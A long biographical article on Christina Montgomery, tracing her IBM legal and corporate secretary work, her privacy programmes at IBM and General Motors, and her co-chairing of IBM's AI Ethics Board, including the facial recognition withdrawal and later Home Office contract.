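# Christina Montgomery: her career from IBM lawyer to chief privacy and trust officer

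## Education and legal career at IBM, 1994 to 2019

Christina Montgomery is an American lawyer who worked at IBM from 1994 to 2025, then became chief privacy and trust officer at General Motors. She became known outside IBM through AI, as chair of the company's internal AI Ethics Board and as a witness beside OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. By then, according to Aspen Ideas' *Christina Montgomery*, she had been at IBM for 29 years. She spent the first 25 of those years practicing commercial law, managing IBM's legal department and handling the business of its board of directors.

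Her posts, some of which overlapped, were these:

- 1994: lawyer for IBM Sales
- presumably before 2013: lawyer for IBM Systems and for IBM Global Technology Services
- 2013 to 2015: cybersecurity counsel
- 2013 to 2018: managing attorney of the law department
- around 1 January 2015 to 2019: corporate secretary
- 2019 to 2025: chief privacy officer, a title that IBM later widened to chief privacy and trust officer
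- from 12 May 2025: chief privacy and trust officer and assistant general counsel at General Motors

A corporate secretary runs a company's board meetings, records, shareholder votes and governance filings. A chief privacy officer is responsible for how a company collects, uses and protects personal data. Montgomery's start date at General Motors comes from *Christina Montgomery*, a notice from NACD, an association of company directors. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported the move the day after she started.

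### Contracts, security and the law department

Montgomery earned a B.A. in English at Binghamton University and a J.D. at Harvard Law School. She joined IBM after a year in private practice. The fullest account of her work there is Worth's *Christina Montgomery*, a short magazine biography, which describes her starting in 1994 as a lawyer supporting IBM Sales. It gives no detail, but a lawyer in that position mostly works on the terms on which customers buy.

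Her work at IBM Systems, the hardware business, was more varied. She handled alliances with other technology companies, divestitures (sales of businesses IBM no longer wanted) and technology licensing contracts. She also supported acquisitions and joint ventures, and advised on intellectual property and on proposals involving open source software. Anyone may read, change and share open source code, but under conditions. A company that builds such code into a product must meet those conditions, some of which can apply to the company's own code, so someone has to read the terms before engineers use it.

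As a lawyer for IBM's Global Technology Services, which ran computer systems for other companies, Montgomery negotiated strategic outsourcing agreements and advised on the security services IBM sold. In a strategic outsourcing agreement, a customer hands over the running of its systems, often for years, and the contract has to specify who pays when something breaks.

In 2013 she returned to security work, providing senior support for two years to cybersecurity teams from across the company, including on proposed laws and regulations. She also became managing attorney in 2013, a job that was more managerial than legal. She oversaw hiring, training, the budget and reorganisation projects for IBM's lawyers worldwide.

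The evidence for this period is thin. *Christina Montgomery*, IBM's biography of her, lists the titles of managing attorney, cybersecurity counsel and corporate secretary, but gives no dates. Worth's account is fuller but reads as if a company supplied it. It lists her duties without naming a deal, client or dispute, so it shows the range of her work before 2015 but not how well she did it. Her work as corporate secretary is easier to trace because a secretary signs documents.

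### Secretary to the board

Montgomery succeeded Michelle Browdy as IBM's vice president, assistant general counsel and secretary between 8 December 2014 and 7 January 2015. Browdy held that title when she signed IBM's *Form 8-K* (2014) of 8 December, and Montgomery held it when she signed the *Form 8-K* (2015) of 7 January. Public companies in the United States use this form to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator. Neither filing announces Montgomery's appointment, but the best guess is 1 January 2015, when IBM's general counsel left office and three other executives changed posts.

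The end date of her term is less certain. She was still signing as secretary on 6 May 2019, when IBM (2019) reported on its purchase of the software company Red Hat. Frank Sedlarcik signed IBM's *Form 8-K* (2019) of 12 November, on the election of a new director. She therefore served at least about four years and four months, which fits Worth's "more than 4 years". These dates also mean she ran the law department's affairs and the board's at the same time for roughly three years.

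IBM's *By-Laws*, in a version later than Montgomery's term as secretary, make the secretary responsible for the minutes of every meeting of the board, its committees and the shareholders. The secretary also sends out notices, keeps the company's records and seal, and sees that IBM files what the law requires. Notice of a special board meeting must give the time and place, and must go out at least four days ahead by post, or at any time before the meeting by a quicker route.

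In most large companies, the secretary's office collects the board papers from the departments and sends them to the directors. At IBM in 2019, the lead director, not the secretary, approved the information that the board received and set the agenda with the chairman. The lead director was an independent director who acted as a counterweight to the chairman. The secretary takes the minutes at meetings, which become the official record of the directors' decisions. In 2018, IBM's board and its committees met 28 times. The board elects the secretary, who is an officer of the company but has no vote on the board.

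### One proposal, from submission to count

Montgomery signed IBM's *2019 Notice of Annual Meeting & Proxy Statement* on 11 March 2019, seven weeks before the meeting in North Charleston, South Carolina. A company sends its shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting, and it lists the matters to be decided and the board's advice on each. Most shareholders of a large company never attend the meeting and instead vote by proxy, authorising someone there to cast their votes as they instruct.

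Her office handled much of the preparation. Shareholders had to submit proposals for the next year's proxy statement to the Office of the Secretary by a November deadline. IBM could then adopt a proposal without a vote, print it with the board's reply, or try to exclude it under SEC rules. The company also had to set a record date, which in 2019 was 1 March. Shareholders at the close of that day had one vote per share, and there were about 890 million shares.

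One of the two shareholder proposals that year came from a person who owned at least 300 shares. The shareholder asked for a policy that the chair of the board be an independent director whenever possible, which IBM could wait to adopt until the next change of chief executive. The proposal was plainly aimed at Virginia Rometty, who was both chairman and chief executive. The shareholder argued that one person should not hold both roles because they differ fundamentally, and that an independent chair would have more time to deal with weak directors. The shareholder added that six directors owned no IBM shares and that the share price had fallen from $179 to $127 in five years.

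The board recommended a vote against. Its main argument was that directors should be free to choose whichever structure suits the moment, as IBM's board had done when it split the two roles during earlier changes of chief executive. It also argued that the lead director already provided independent oversight, because he could call meetings of the independent directors and chaired a session without management at every board meeting. Finally, it said that the proposer had offered no evidence that a split would improve oversight at IBM or raise the value of its shares, and that shareholders had voted the idea down every time.

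Stockholders again rejected the proposal, with 318,746,525 votes against (59.5%) and 216,879,281 for (40.5%), according to IBM's *Form 8-K* (2019). The percentages exclude 7,856,550 abstentions because New York law, under which IBM is incorporated, does not count an abstention as a vote cast. Employees of IBM's transfer agent, the firm that keeps its share register, counted the votes, and inspectors from another firm certified the count. The proposal was advisory, so a majority would not have bound the board. Still, 40.5% was a large share of the vote for a proposal that came from the owner of 300 shares and that the board opposed.

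Montgomery signed the proxy statement, but the board made the recommendation, and the arguments were not necessarily her own. She was responsible for getting the proposal, the reply and the voting rules to shareholders in proper form and on time.

### Talking to investors

Knowing what large shareholders think helps a company prepare its proxy statement. IBM contacted more than 100 of its biggest investors every year, and between the 2018 and 2019 meetings its directors and senior managers met investors who owned over 30% of the shares voted in 2018. Montgomery also dealt with smaller holders. In an April 2017 letter about voting their shares (IBM, 2017), she invited shareholders to telephone her with questions.

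One exchange between Montgomery and an investor survives in her own words. In November 2015, New York City's pension funds proposed that IBM adopt proxy access, a rule that lets long-term shareholders list their own board candidates in the company's proxy statement alongside the board's. Without it, a challenger has to produce and send out separate voting materials. The SEC (2015) released correspondence that shows the sequence of events almost day by day.

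The funds had to prove that they had owned IBM shares continuously for a year up to the day they submitted the proposal. Their letter and the bank's proof of ownership were both dated 4 November, but the postmark was 5 November, so the proof was one day short. IBM pointed out the gap in a notice that arrived on 12 November and gave the funds 14 days to fix it. The city comptroller's office, which acts for the funds, replied on 11 December, admitted the lapse and blamed an office move. A week later, IBM's outside lawyers asked the SEC's staff to agree that the company could exclude the proposal.

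On 22 December, Montgomery wrote to the comptroller's office at the request of Shirley Ann Jackson, the director who chaired the board's governance committee. She said IBM would go ahead with excluding the funds' proposal unless they withdrew it, because fairness to all shareholders required the company to apply the SEC's rules consistently. She offered a meeting and promised to pass on the funds' views to Jackson and the committee. A week later, the comptroller's office withdrew the proposal. It said it was disappointed, but it accepted the meeting and reserved the right to try again.

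The letter is typical of the job, in that Montgomery delivers a refusal that others have decided on and leaves room for further discussion. IBM was right on the narrow point, because the funds had missed a clear requirement and then the deadline for fixing the problem. But a long-standing shareholder might reasonably have thought it petty to deny a vote over a late correction, and the exclusion gave the board only a year's delay.

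*IBM shareholders back proxy access* (2017), a report in the trade magazine Corporate Secretary, describes how the funds returned with a proxy access proposal for the 2017 meeting. The board objected that special interest groups with as little as 3% of the shares could nominate directors to serve their own agendas. That objection was hard to sustain by then, because more than 400 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Exxon Mobil, already had a proxy access rule at the 3% level, according to CalPERS (2017), the pension fund for California's public employees. The proposal passed by 357,727,206 votes to 244,249,954, or 59.4%. Montgomery signed IBM's *Form 8-K* (2017) of 28 April, which reported the count.

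In December the board adopted its own version, which she reported in IBM's *Form 8-K* (2017) of the 15th. A shareholder, or a group of up to 20, that had held 3% of the shares for three years could now nominate two candidates or 20% of the board, whichever was greater. The funds had asked for two candidates or 25% of the board. Shareholders elected 13 directors that year, so if fractions round down, the board's version allowed two candidates and the funds' version would have allowed three.

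Montgomery was probably responsible for little of this change. IBM (2020) later attributed it to the shareholder vote, and the credit for that vote belongs to the pension funds and the investors who sided with them. Her letter shows that she relayed views between investors and directors, but it is not evidence that she changed anyone's mind.

Through the same conversations, Montgomery saw interest in privacy grow before it became her job. She told Bryant, in *IBM’s CPO ‘on the cutting edge’ of technology in privacy*, that privacy was not a prominent topic for investors or boards in 2015. Four years later they were asking about it routinely. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, began to apply in May 2018, while Montgomery was still corporate secretary. She became IBM's chief privacy officer in 2019.

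## Running the privacy programme at IBM and then at General Motors

Montgomery became IBM's chief privacy officer between May and November 2019, assuming that she stopped being corporate secretary when she took the post. She called herself "newly named" in *What America needs in a national consumer privacy law*, a Fox Business article that mentions a statement chief executives had made in September, so she most likely took the post in the summer or autumn. A form that IBM filed with the Rhode Island Secretary of State (2020) in February lists her successor, Frank Sedlarcik (spelled "Sedlarick"), as secretary, but he had held that job for at least three months by then.

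Montgomery was apparently IBM's fourth chief privacy officer. IBM created the post in 2000 for Harriet Pearson, according to International Business Times' *IBM Names Peters New Chief Privacy Officer*. Christina Peters, who had worked in IBM's privacy unit since 2010, took over around the start of November 2012, when the IAPP (2012), the privacy profession's association, reported her appointment. Cristina Cabella had replaced her by June 2017, the date of Silicon Republic's *IBM's Cristina Cabella* (2017). Cabella was a lawyer based in Italy who had become IBM's European data privacy officer in 2005. The IAPP's *IBM appoints Italy-based Cabella as CPO* said the GDPR may have influenced the choice of a European.

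Montgomery had less background in privacy than Peters or Cabella. She told Bryant that she first dealt with the subject in the early 2000s, as general counsel to what became IBM's security business. By her account, IBM wanted someone close to the heads of its businesses who could formalise how it governed privacy, so that the programme would work worldwide and anticipate new rules. It also wanted someone to get an AI ethics board working. Nearly five years of working with the board of directors had given her the contacts. They matter because sales, personnel and product teams hold most of the data a privacy office is responsible for, and the privacy officer has to persuade them to change how they work. This is her own explanation of why she got the job, and she gave it two years later.

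### One standard for every country

IBM had long used separate local processes to comply with each country's privacy law. Montgomery described the privacy team at the time as "relatively small" and "compliance-focused". The GDPR made the country-by-country approach hard to keep up. It covers companies outside the EU that sell to people there, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. IBM's 2019 proxy statement reported revenue of $79.6 billion for 2018, so the maximum fine would have been about $3.2 billion.

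According to IBM's case study of its privacy programme (2023), the company spent the three years before the May 2018 deadline preparing for the GDPR. Montgomery therefore inherited the decision to move to a global standard, and she ran and extended IBM's Unified Privacy Framework. The case study is probably a couple of years older than its date, because it puts total GDPR fines at nearly €300 million, and a single fine on Amazon exceeded that in July 2021. If so, the framework was in use within about two years of her appointment.

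The framework depended on a shared vocabulary. Lawyers and data specialists spent more than a year agreeing on names and definitions for over 150 types of data. Without common terms, a search for one department's "client contacts" would miss another's "account holders". IBM also built a central catalogue of metadata, or descriptions of the data, where staff could look up what kinds of personal information the company was using, who was using it and where it was stored.

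IBM's lawyers merged the privacy laws that applied to the company into one list of controls, the Enterprise Privacy Baseline. When a new law came along, they could compare it with the list and work only on the gaps. For example, California's Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, lets Californians see and delete the data a company holds about them. IBM already had to do this for Europeans under the GDPR. The Californian right to stop a company selling one's data had no exact equivalent in the GDPR, so it would have needed new work. IBM reports that the Californian law took a fraction of the effort that the GDPR had, but does not specify the fraction.

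The catalogue was most obviously useful when somebody asked IBM what data it held about them. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to answer. IBM's shorter account of the framework mentions a system that tracked each request from arrival to reply, and another that recorded what people had consented to. Without a catalogue, someone would have had to check more than 6,000 internal processes and data stores across 400 legal entities and 170 countries.

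IBM also ran a worldwide programme of privacy assessments and used a system to send them out and track them. In most companies, a team must complete such an assessment before it launches a product or process, stating what personal data it will use and why, who will see the data and how long the company will keep it. A privacy lead in each business unit put the procedures in place and followed up on problems. This arrangement seems sensible, since a central office cannot know thousands of processes in detail. But IBM does not report how often an assessment stopped or changed a product, which would be the best evidence that the reviews had an effect.

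No single global standard will satisfy every law that restricts sending data abroad. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that had let companies transfer personal data from Europe to the United States. Many companies fell back on standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the European Commission had approved for such transfers, but the Commission replaced those in June 2021. IBM had 13,000 suppliers, so it had many contracts to check. Montgomery told Bryant that a typical day could include work on the clauses or on China's new Personal Information Protection Law. She said she had sometimes wished she worked for a company that sold shoes, where a lawyer would not also have to understand the technology.

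All this evidence comes from IBM, and most of it comes from sales material for a software product that offered customers the same vocabulary. The case study gives figures for the size of the task but none for the results, such as the number of complaints or the time it took to answer a request, and it doesn't name Montgomery. It is good evidence of the programme's design, but weak evidence of how well the programme worked or how much of it was her doing.

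### From privacy to AI

Much of this system is useful for AI as well. A company that trains a model on personal data needs to know where the data came from and whether people agreed to that use, and a good privacy catalogue should already record both. Other questions, such as whether the model treats some groups of people worse than others, need new checks. When an interviewer for Mastercard's *Two tech optimists on the intersection of data privacy and AI* asked in early 2024 how IBM's AI governance was preparing it for regulation, Montgomery began with the growth of privacy law since the GDPR. It is harder to tell how much of its privacy procedure IBM carried over to AI, though it put her in charge of both.

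At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about AI's effect on employment. Montgomery gave her own role as an example of "a job that didn't exist when I joined IBM", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). She added that her team of AI governance professionals held roles that IBM had begun to create about three years earlier.

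Her first point is true, since IBM created the chief privacy officer post six years after she arrived. But it is a weak argument about AI, because the job grew out of the internet and privacy law. The AI governance team is a better example, although she did not give its size. Even so, new oversight jobs are little comfort to people whose jobs AI removes.

### One privacy law for the United States

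As part of her job, Montgomery also argued for changes in the law. Her Fox Business article asked Congress for a federal privacy law that would let consumers see, correct and delete the data companies held about them. IBM's chief executive had made a similar request with 50 others. Montgomery conceded that corporate pledges and good practice were not enough to police bad actors. She wanted the same rules in all 50 states and warned that differing state rules would stifle innovation.

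A single federal law also suited IBM commercially. One law is cheaper to follow than fifty, and IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, had less to lose from consumer rights than companies that depend on advertising. The harder question is whether a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed or replace their laws altogether. Montgomery did not address this directly, but she asked for a framework that was "seamless" across the states, which implies replacement. Californians could then have lost protections if Congress had passed a law weaker than California's, but it had passed no such law by the time she left IBM.

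By November 2022 she was putting more emphasis on the dangers of regulation, though she had objected to a patchwork of rules from the start. In CyberWire's *Caveat 11.3.22* (2022), a podcast interview, she worried that regulators and the "splinternet", the division of the internet into zones with different rules, would hinder necessary uses of data and hurt the economy.

### Changes of title

IBM widened her title to chief privacy and trust officer between 29 November 2022, when GRC World Forums still billed her as chief privacy officer for a conference session, and the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. The new title added no duty that an outsider can see. IBM's biography of her under the longer title lists the same work as Worth's does under the shorter one, the privacy programme and the AI Ethics Board. Tapestry Networks' *Christina Montgomery*, a biography from a firm that organises meetings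 of executives and directors, gives her the same title but a wider remit of "privacy, data and AI governance". Either her job grew without a change of title, or IBM began to describe it more fully.

She was still chief privacy and trust officer on 30 January 2024, when the IAPP (2024) announced that she was joining its board. By the time she left IBM, her title was chief privacy and responsible technology officer, according to NACD's notice. Its description of her IBM job matches Tapestry's almost word for word, so the last title was probably a new name for work she was already doing.

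She had also recently served as acting vice president of global government and regulatory affairs, according to NACD. The Org's *Christina Montgomery*, a profile in a directory of company staff, describes her as leading a global team that worked on digital trade, preparing workers for AI, and technology regulation. The profile omits "acting" from her title and should be read with some caution.

This was an awkward post to combine with privacy, if Montgomery held both at once. A privacy officer has to make the company obey the rules, while a head of government affairs tries to influence them. Someone who does both knows how burdensome a proposed law would be in practice, but may be tempted to oppose whatever would be tedious to carry out. It is unclear how long she spent in the acting post or what she achieved there.

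### General Motors and its drivers' data

When Montgomery left for General Motors in May 2025, an IBM spokesman declined to tell Bloomberg Law whether the company would replace her. IBM does not appear to have announced a successor since. At GM she took charge of privacy strategy and compliance, including data and AI governance and incident response. The duties resemble her old ones, but IBM mostly handles information on behalf of other companies, whereas GM collects it directly from people driving its cars.

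Montgomery arrived at GM during a federal case over its handling of drivers' data. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused GM and its subsidiary OnStar of selling data on drivers' location and behaviour without proper consent. OnStar provides emergency help and traffic information. The FTC said that GM encouraged buyers to sign up for OnStar and for Smart Driver, a feature it often presented as a way for drivers to assess their own habits, and that some customers did not know they had joined.

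Their cars then recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, along with their location, in some cases every three seconds. GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals, and insurers used the files to set prices or refuse cover. One customer complained to GM: "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

*GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that state attorneys general date the conduct from 2016 to 2024. GM ended Smart Driver in 2024, after the New York Times exposed the sales. All of this, and the FTC's proposed settlement, came before Montgomery joined the company, so she is not responsible for it.

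Carrying out the settlement, however, was part of her job. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) reported on 14 January 2026 that the FTC had made its order final. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it needs drivers' express consent before it collects or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to the emergency services. It must also let all US consumers request a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and, where the car has the technology, turn off precise location tracking. The FTC listed no fine among the terms, though each later violation could cost GM up to $51,744. The main terms match those of the January 2025 proposal, so Montgomery probably had little influence on them.

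On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle a suit by 36 states. The states alleged that dealership staff earned bonuses for enrolling customers. They also alleged that GM had wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them, then quietly removed them from Smart Driver without withdrawing the data it had already sold. GM must now collect less driving data, supervise dealership staff more closely and run a full privacy programme with internal and external assessments. A GM spokesperson told Smalley that the agreement concerned a product GM had already ended and reinforced its earlier steps to strengthen privacy. Texas, which sued GM separately in 2024, was still pursuing its case.

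Montgomery was a logical choice for the job because much of what GM now has to do, from recording consent to answering requests for data, resembles work she ran at IBM. It is too early to judge how well she has done it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows versions of GM's US privacy statement dated 24 June 2025 and 17 June 2026, but neither can be credited to her personally, and the first came only six weeks after she started. Whether she still holds the post in late 2026 is unconfirmed. The external assessments should provide better evidence of GM's privacy work if GM or the states publish them.

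## Leading IBM's AI Ethics Board

IBM's AI Ethics Board was an internal committee, with members from several departments, that set AI ethics policy and reviewed sensitive uses of the technology. Montgomery led it with Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at IBM Research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) and IBM's biography of Montgomery say that she chaired the board, while NACD says that she "created and co-chaired" it.

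Montgomery's accurate title is co-chair, which she used in her written Senate testimony, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023). A paper by IBM (2024) on the board's first five years also lists her and Rossi as co-chairs. Malcolm Gladwell, the presenter of the podcast *AI Governance, Trust, and Business* (2023), called her the chair, but she described herself as co-chair in the interview.

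### Who started the board

The word "created" is harder to defend, because the idea for the board predates Montgomery's involvement. Rossi joined IBM in 2015 to work on AI ethics and brought together 40 colleagues to explore the subject. According to the World Economic Forum's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021), the group published a paper that committed IBM to several steps, including an internal ethics board. Baram's *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (2021) credits Rossi with starting the process that led to the board.

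According to IBM, the board received its mandate in 2019, the year Montgomery became chief privacy officer. *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021), a summary of a longer World Economic Forum case study of IBM, dates the joint leadership from the same year. The original commitment was that the board would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development of AI. By Montgomery's account, IBM still needed someone to get the board working, so in 2019 it probably had little more than a plan. In a 2024 talk, *Congressional Testimony on AI Ethics*, she said she had spent three years building accountability for AI at IBM before the May 2023 hearing, so the serious work probably began around 2020. It is fairest to credit Rossi with the idea and Montgomery with doing much to turn it into a working procedure.

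The co-chairs had very different backgrounds. According to IBM's *Francesca Rossi*, Rossi spent 22 years in academia, including as a professor at the University of Padua, before she turned to ethical questions. Montgomery could draw on her contacts in management and her privacy staff. Her office also housed a project office for AI ethics, which helped set the board's agenda, passed information between the groups involved and briefed members on company strategy, according to a 2023 article the co-chairs wrote together for IBM. As corporate secretary, by contrast, Montgomery had served a board whose agenda others set. IBM doesn't describe a formal division of work between the two, but Montgomery presumably ran the process while Rossi brought technical knowledge and contacts among researchers.

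### How a review worked

If an IBM business unit wanted to sell a client a system for ranking job applicants, for example, the team would first go to the unit's focal point under IBM's process. This is an employee who handles AI ethics questions and refers hard cases to the board. Focal points were also supposed to look for problems themselves rather than wait for teams to come forward.

The assessment covered the type of data behind the technology, who would use it and where, and whether it could later be used for another, harmful purpose. For the ranking system, a focal point might ask whether data from past hiring decisions had biased it, which countries' employment laws applied, and whether the client could reuse the scores to choose whom to dismiss.

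The focal point could clear a project if the risk was low. IBM, citing findings by the research firm Gartner, says this sped up simple cases and left the board more time for the rest. A company with more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries needed some filter, but this one relied heavily on the focal points, who worked in the same units that wanted the sales. If one of them cleared a risky project by mistake, or under pressure from a manager, the board might never have heard of it.

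A difficult case went to the board. In her 2024 talk, Montgomery said its members included lawyers, researchers, salespeople, product teams, and specialists in policy, communications and human resources. The five-year paper quotes six members besides the co-chairs, all of them IBM employees, including the company's chief sustainability officer, the research scientist Kush Varshney, and Ritika Gunnar, who ran product management for its data and AI software. The mix is sensible for judging a proposal, since a lawyer and an engineer will notice different problems in the same ranking system. It also meant that people who made and sold the products helped review them.

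The board seems usually to have granted approval with conditions, which IBM calls guardrails. For the ranking system, it might have required a human recruiter to make the final choice, or barred the client from using the scores for anything but hiring. IBM gives the board a role in "decision-making", which presumably includes the power to refuse, but the five-year paper describes the board only as setting guardrails.

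The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversaw the board and helped decide how much risk the company would accept. IBM does not describe an appeal procedure, but a committee with that authority could presumably overrule the board to allow or stop a deal.

IBM (2023) says it made the results of the board's reviews available to all employees, including the focal points. This is one of the better features of the system, because a focal point with a new case can look up what the board decided in a similar one. Outsiders cannot look up these decisions, and the five-year paper does not give the number of focal points, cases reviewed or proposals refused.

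The board's other work included ethics training. By the end of 2023, IBM had trained more than 600 suppliers in technology ethics, towards a goal of 1,000 by 2025, and all its employees received some AI ethics training each year. The board also published a white paper on foundation models, the large models behind systems such as chatbots. IBM developed this into the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of more than 60 risks, and built it into watsonx.governance, a product it sells to help customers manage their AI. Montgomery said in the 2023 podcast that the board and her own team had worked closely with the product's developers. This work made the board commercially useful to IBM, which probably helped the board survive, but none of it shows that IBM ever lost a sale because of the board.

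### The withdrawal from facial recognition

The best-known decision linked to the board is IBM's withdrawal from general-purpose facial recognition. On 8 June 2020, during the protests that followed George Floyd's murder, chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote to members of Congress that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported that the company also opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Three years later, Montgomery told the Senate that the board had been "central" to the decision, which took account of the technology's risks and the public debate about it.

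One risk was error. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft had tested commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. IBM's was wrong almost 35% of the time for darker-skinned women and less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. The finding was known inside IBM. *Operationalising responsible AI*, which Garnavi wrote as an IBM consultant, cites the 2018 study as an example of the problems with facial recognition in law enforcement.

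The other risk was misuse, which better accuracy does not prevent and may make worse, because a system that recognises everyone equally well is also better at tracking people around a city. A company could respond to the first risk by improving its software, so IBM's decision to stop selling it suggests that it took misuse seriously, or that it saw little future in the business. It is unclear how much revenue IBM gave up.

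The promise in Krishna's letter was narrower than some headlines suggested. Peters (2020), in *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology*, reported that the company would stop developing and researching the technology as well as selling it. The sentence in the letter covered only the "general purpose" products IBM offered, and did not clearly rule out building a custom system for a single customer.

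Later in 2020, IBM signed a £7 million contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, for a platform that would let police search several databases. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that the platform would include searches using the Police National Database's biometric matching system.

A larger contract followed in July 2023, two months after Montgomery's testimony. Wilding's investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Verge, *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, found that IBM had agreed to build a biometrics platform for the Home Office for £54.7 million. The first stage was fingerprint matching, followed by face matching for immigration officials and finally for law enforcement. UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher* gives the term as five years, with options for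 up to three more.

The platform compares one photograph with a database of faces. Engineers call this one-to-many matching, as opposed to the one-to-one check that unlocks a phone. In September 2020, IBM had described one-to-many systems as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling and other abuses.

An IBM spokesman told Wilding that the contract was consistent with the 2020 commitment. He said the platform helped police and immigration services identify suspects, was not used for mass surveillance, and could not accept video, which a system normally needs to pick faces out of a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no use of one-to-many facial recognition was compatible with human rights law. The dispute was partly about what "general purpose" means, a point Biometric Update made in its headline, *IBM facial recognition contract provokes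 debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*.

IBM has the stronger argument about wording. A database search built for one ministry is not a general-purpose product, and searching for a suspect is different from scanning a crowd. But the company had singled out one-to-many matching as the most dangerous kind of facial recognition, and three years later it agreed to supply it to the police, who were at the centre of the 2020 debate. Anyone who took the letter as a statement of principle had reason to feel misled. Amazon and Microsoft had stopped selling facial recognition to US police departments in June 2020. Their promise was easier to check because it specified the customer, though it would not have prevented a sale to the British police either.

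It is unclear what the ethics board did about the contract. The contract seems like a case that a focal point should refer, because it was a new use of a technology that IBM had partly abandoned on ethical grounds. The board may have reviewed it and attached conditions, and the lack of video could have been one of them. But IBM's spokesman did not mention a review, and the five-year paper discusses neither the contract nor the 2020 withdrawal. Montgomery's word "central" is therefore the main public evidence of the board's role in its most famous decision.

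### Can a company's own board restrain it?

The obvious objection to an internal ethics board like IBM's is that it answers to the company whose sales it reviews. IBM employed the board's members, and its senior leaders oversaw them and helped set the limit on risk. If the board and the head of a business unit had disagreed over a large contract, the people settling the dispute would also have been responsible for IBM's revenue.

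Ganapini, who disclosed that she was working with a research team led by Rossi, praised IBM for taking the lead but thought companies could be fully trustworthy only alongside independent oversight bodies, clear laws and an informed public. She was summarising the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), a case study in which IBM willingly took part. Its stated purpose was to encourage other organisations to adopt similar methods, so it does not provide the independent oversight she called for.

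In her testimony, Montgomery argued that society grants a company its licence to operate, and that if businesses use AI irresponsibly, "customers will vote with their wallets". On this view, a board that blocks a bad product protects later sales, so the company's interests and the public's mostly coincide. Rossi similarly told Baram that a company should avoid actions that would destroy its clients' trust, even if they are legal.

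The argument is strongest when the customer bears the harm. An employer that buys a biased hiring system may face lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has good reason to prefer a careful supplier. IBM sells mostly to large organisations, many of them in regulated industries, so the argument is more plausible for IBM than for most technology companies.

It works much less well when the harm falls on people other than the customer. The customer for the British platform was the Home Office, which wanted face matching and was unlikely to punish IBM for providing it. The people who might suffer from a false match were immigrants and suspects, who have no contract with IBM to cancel. Customers also can't react to what they don't know about, and the board's decisions were visible only inside IBM.

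In her 2024 talk, Montgomery argued for open AI models so that universities, regulators and other outsiders could test the technology, "instead of one company saying no, trust me, it's safe". Her argument against secrecy also applies to ethics boards. She called ethical principles "meaningless without a mechanism for holding yourself accountable", and IBM had built such a mechanism, but outsiders still had to take the company's word that it worked.

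An internal board has one advantage over an outside auditor: it can see a proposal before anyone has built or sold it, when changes are cheap. That makes a strong case for having such a board, but there is a much weaker case for relying on it.

IBM could settle much of the doubt by publishing yearly figures for the cases that focal points cleared or referred, and for those that the board approved, restricted or refused. Few refusals would not prove that the board was weak, since teams may drop bad ideas when they know a review is coming. IBM would reveal more by describing a few cases in which the board stopped or changed a profitable deal against the selling unit's wishes, and any in which the Policy Advisory Committee overruled the board. It could also report whether anyone checked later that clients had kept to the conditions. IBM already circulates review results among its employees,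 so a summary with the clients' names removed should not be hard to produce.

### The board since May 2025

The board is now called the IBM Responsible Technology Board, and IBM says it oversees decisions about AI and other emerging technologies. The new name probably reflects existing practice, because the 2024 paper already described reviews of "AI and other technology" uses. IBM may have renamed the board before Montgomery left, since her last title there also included the words "responsible technology". It is unclear who replaced her as co-chair, and there is no public sign that the review procedure has changed.

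In April 2026, IBM's shareholders could vote on a proposal asking the company to report on how it removes bias from its AI models, including the risk that efforts to avoid unequal outcomes make the models less accurate. Boardroom Alpha, a site that tracks company filings, identifies the proposer as the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank. IBM's *Proxy Statement* (2026) recommended a vote against the proposal, though it also listed responsible and ethical AI among the subjects investors had asked about that year.

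According to CIO's *IBM shareholder proposal demands IBM defend AI bias protocols* (2026), IBM argued that most of the information was already public, in its technical reports and its submissions to a Stanford index of AI companies' openness. Several analysts agreed IBM disclosed more than most competitors. One, Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group, thought AI suppliers in general were shifting responsibility for bias onto their customers, and called for independent audits and clearer disclosure.

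IBM's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that the proposal won only 2.4% of the vote. At the same meeting, 37.3% defied the directors' advice by supporting a right to act by written consent, so shareholders were not simply following the directors on everything. But the 2.4% result is a poor guide to how many shareholders would support publishing the ethics board's decisions, because the proposal was about bias in models and came from a group worried that companies were correcting too much of it.

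## Advising the US government and testifying to Congress

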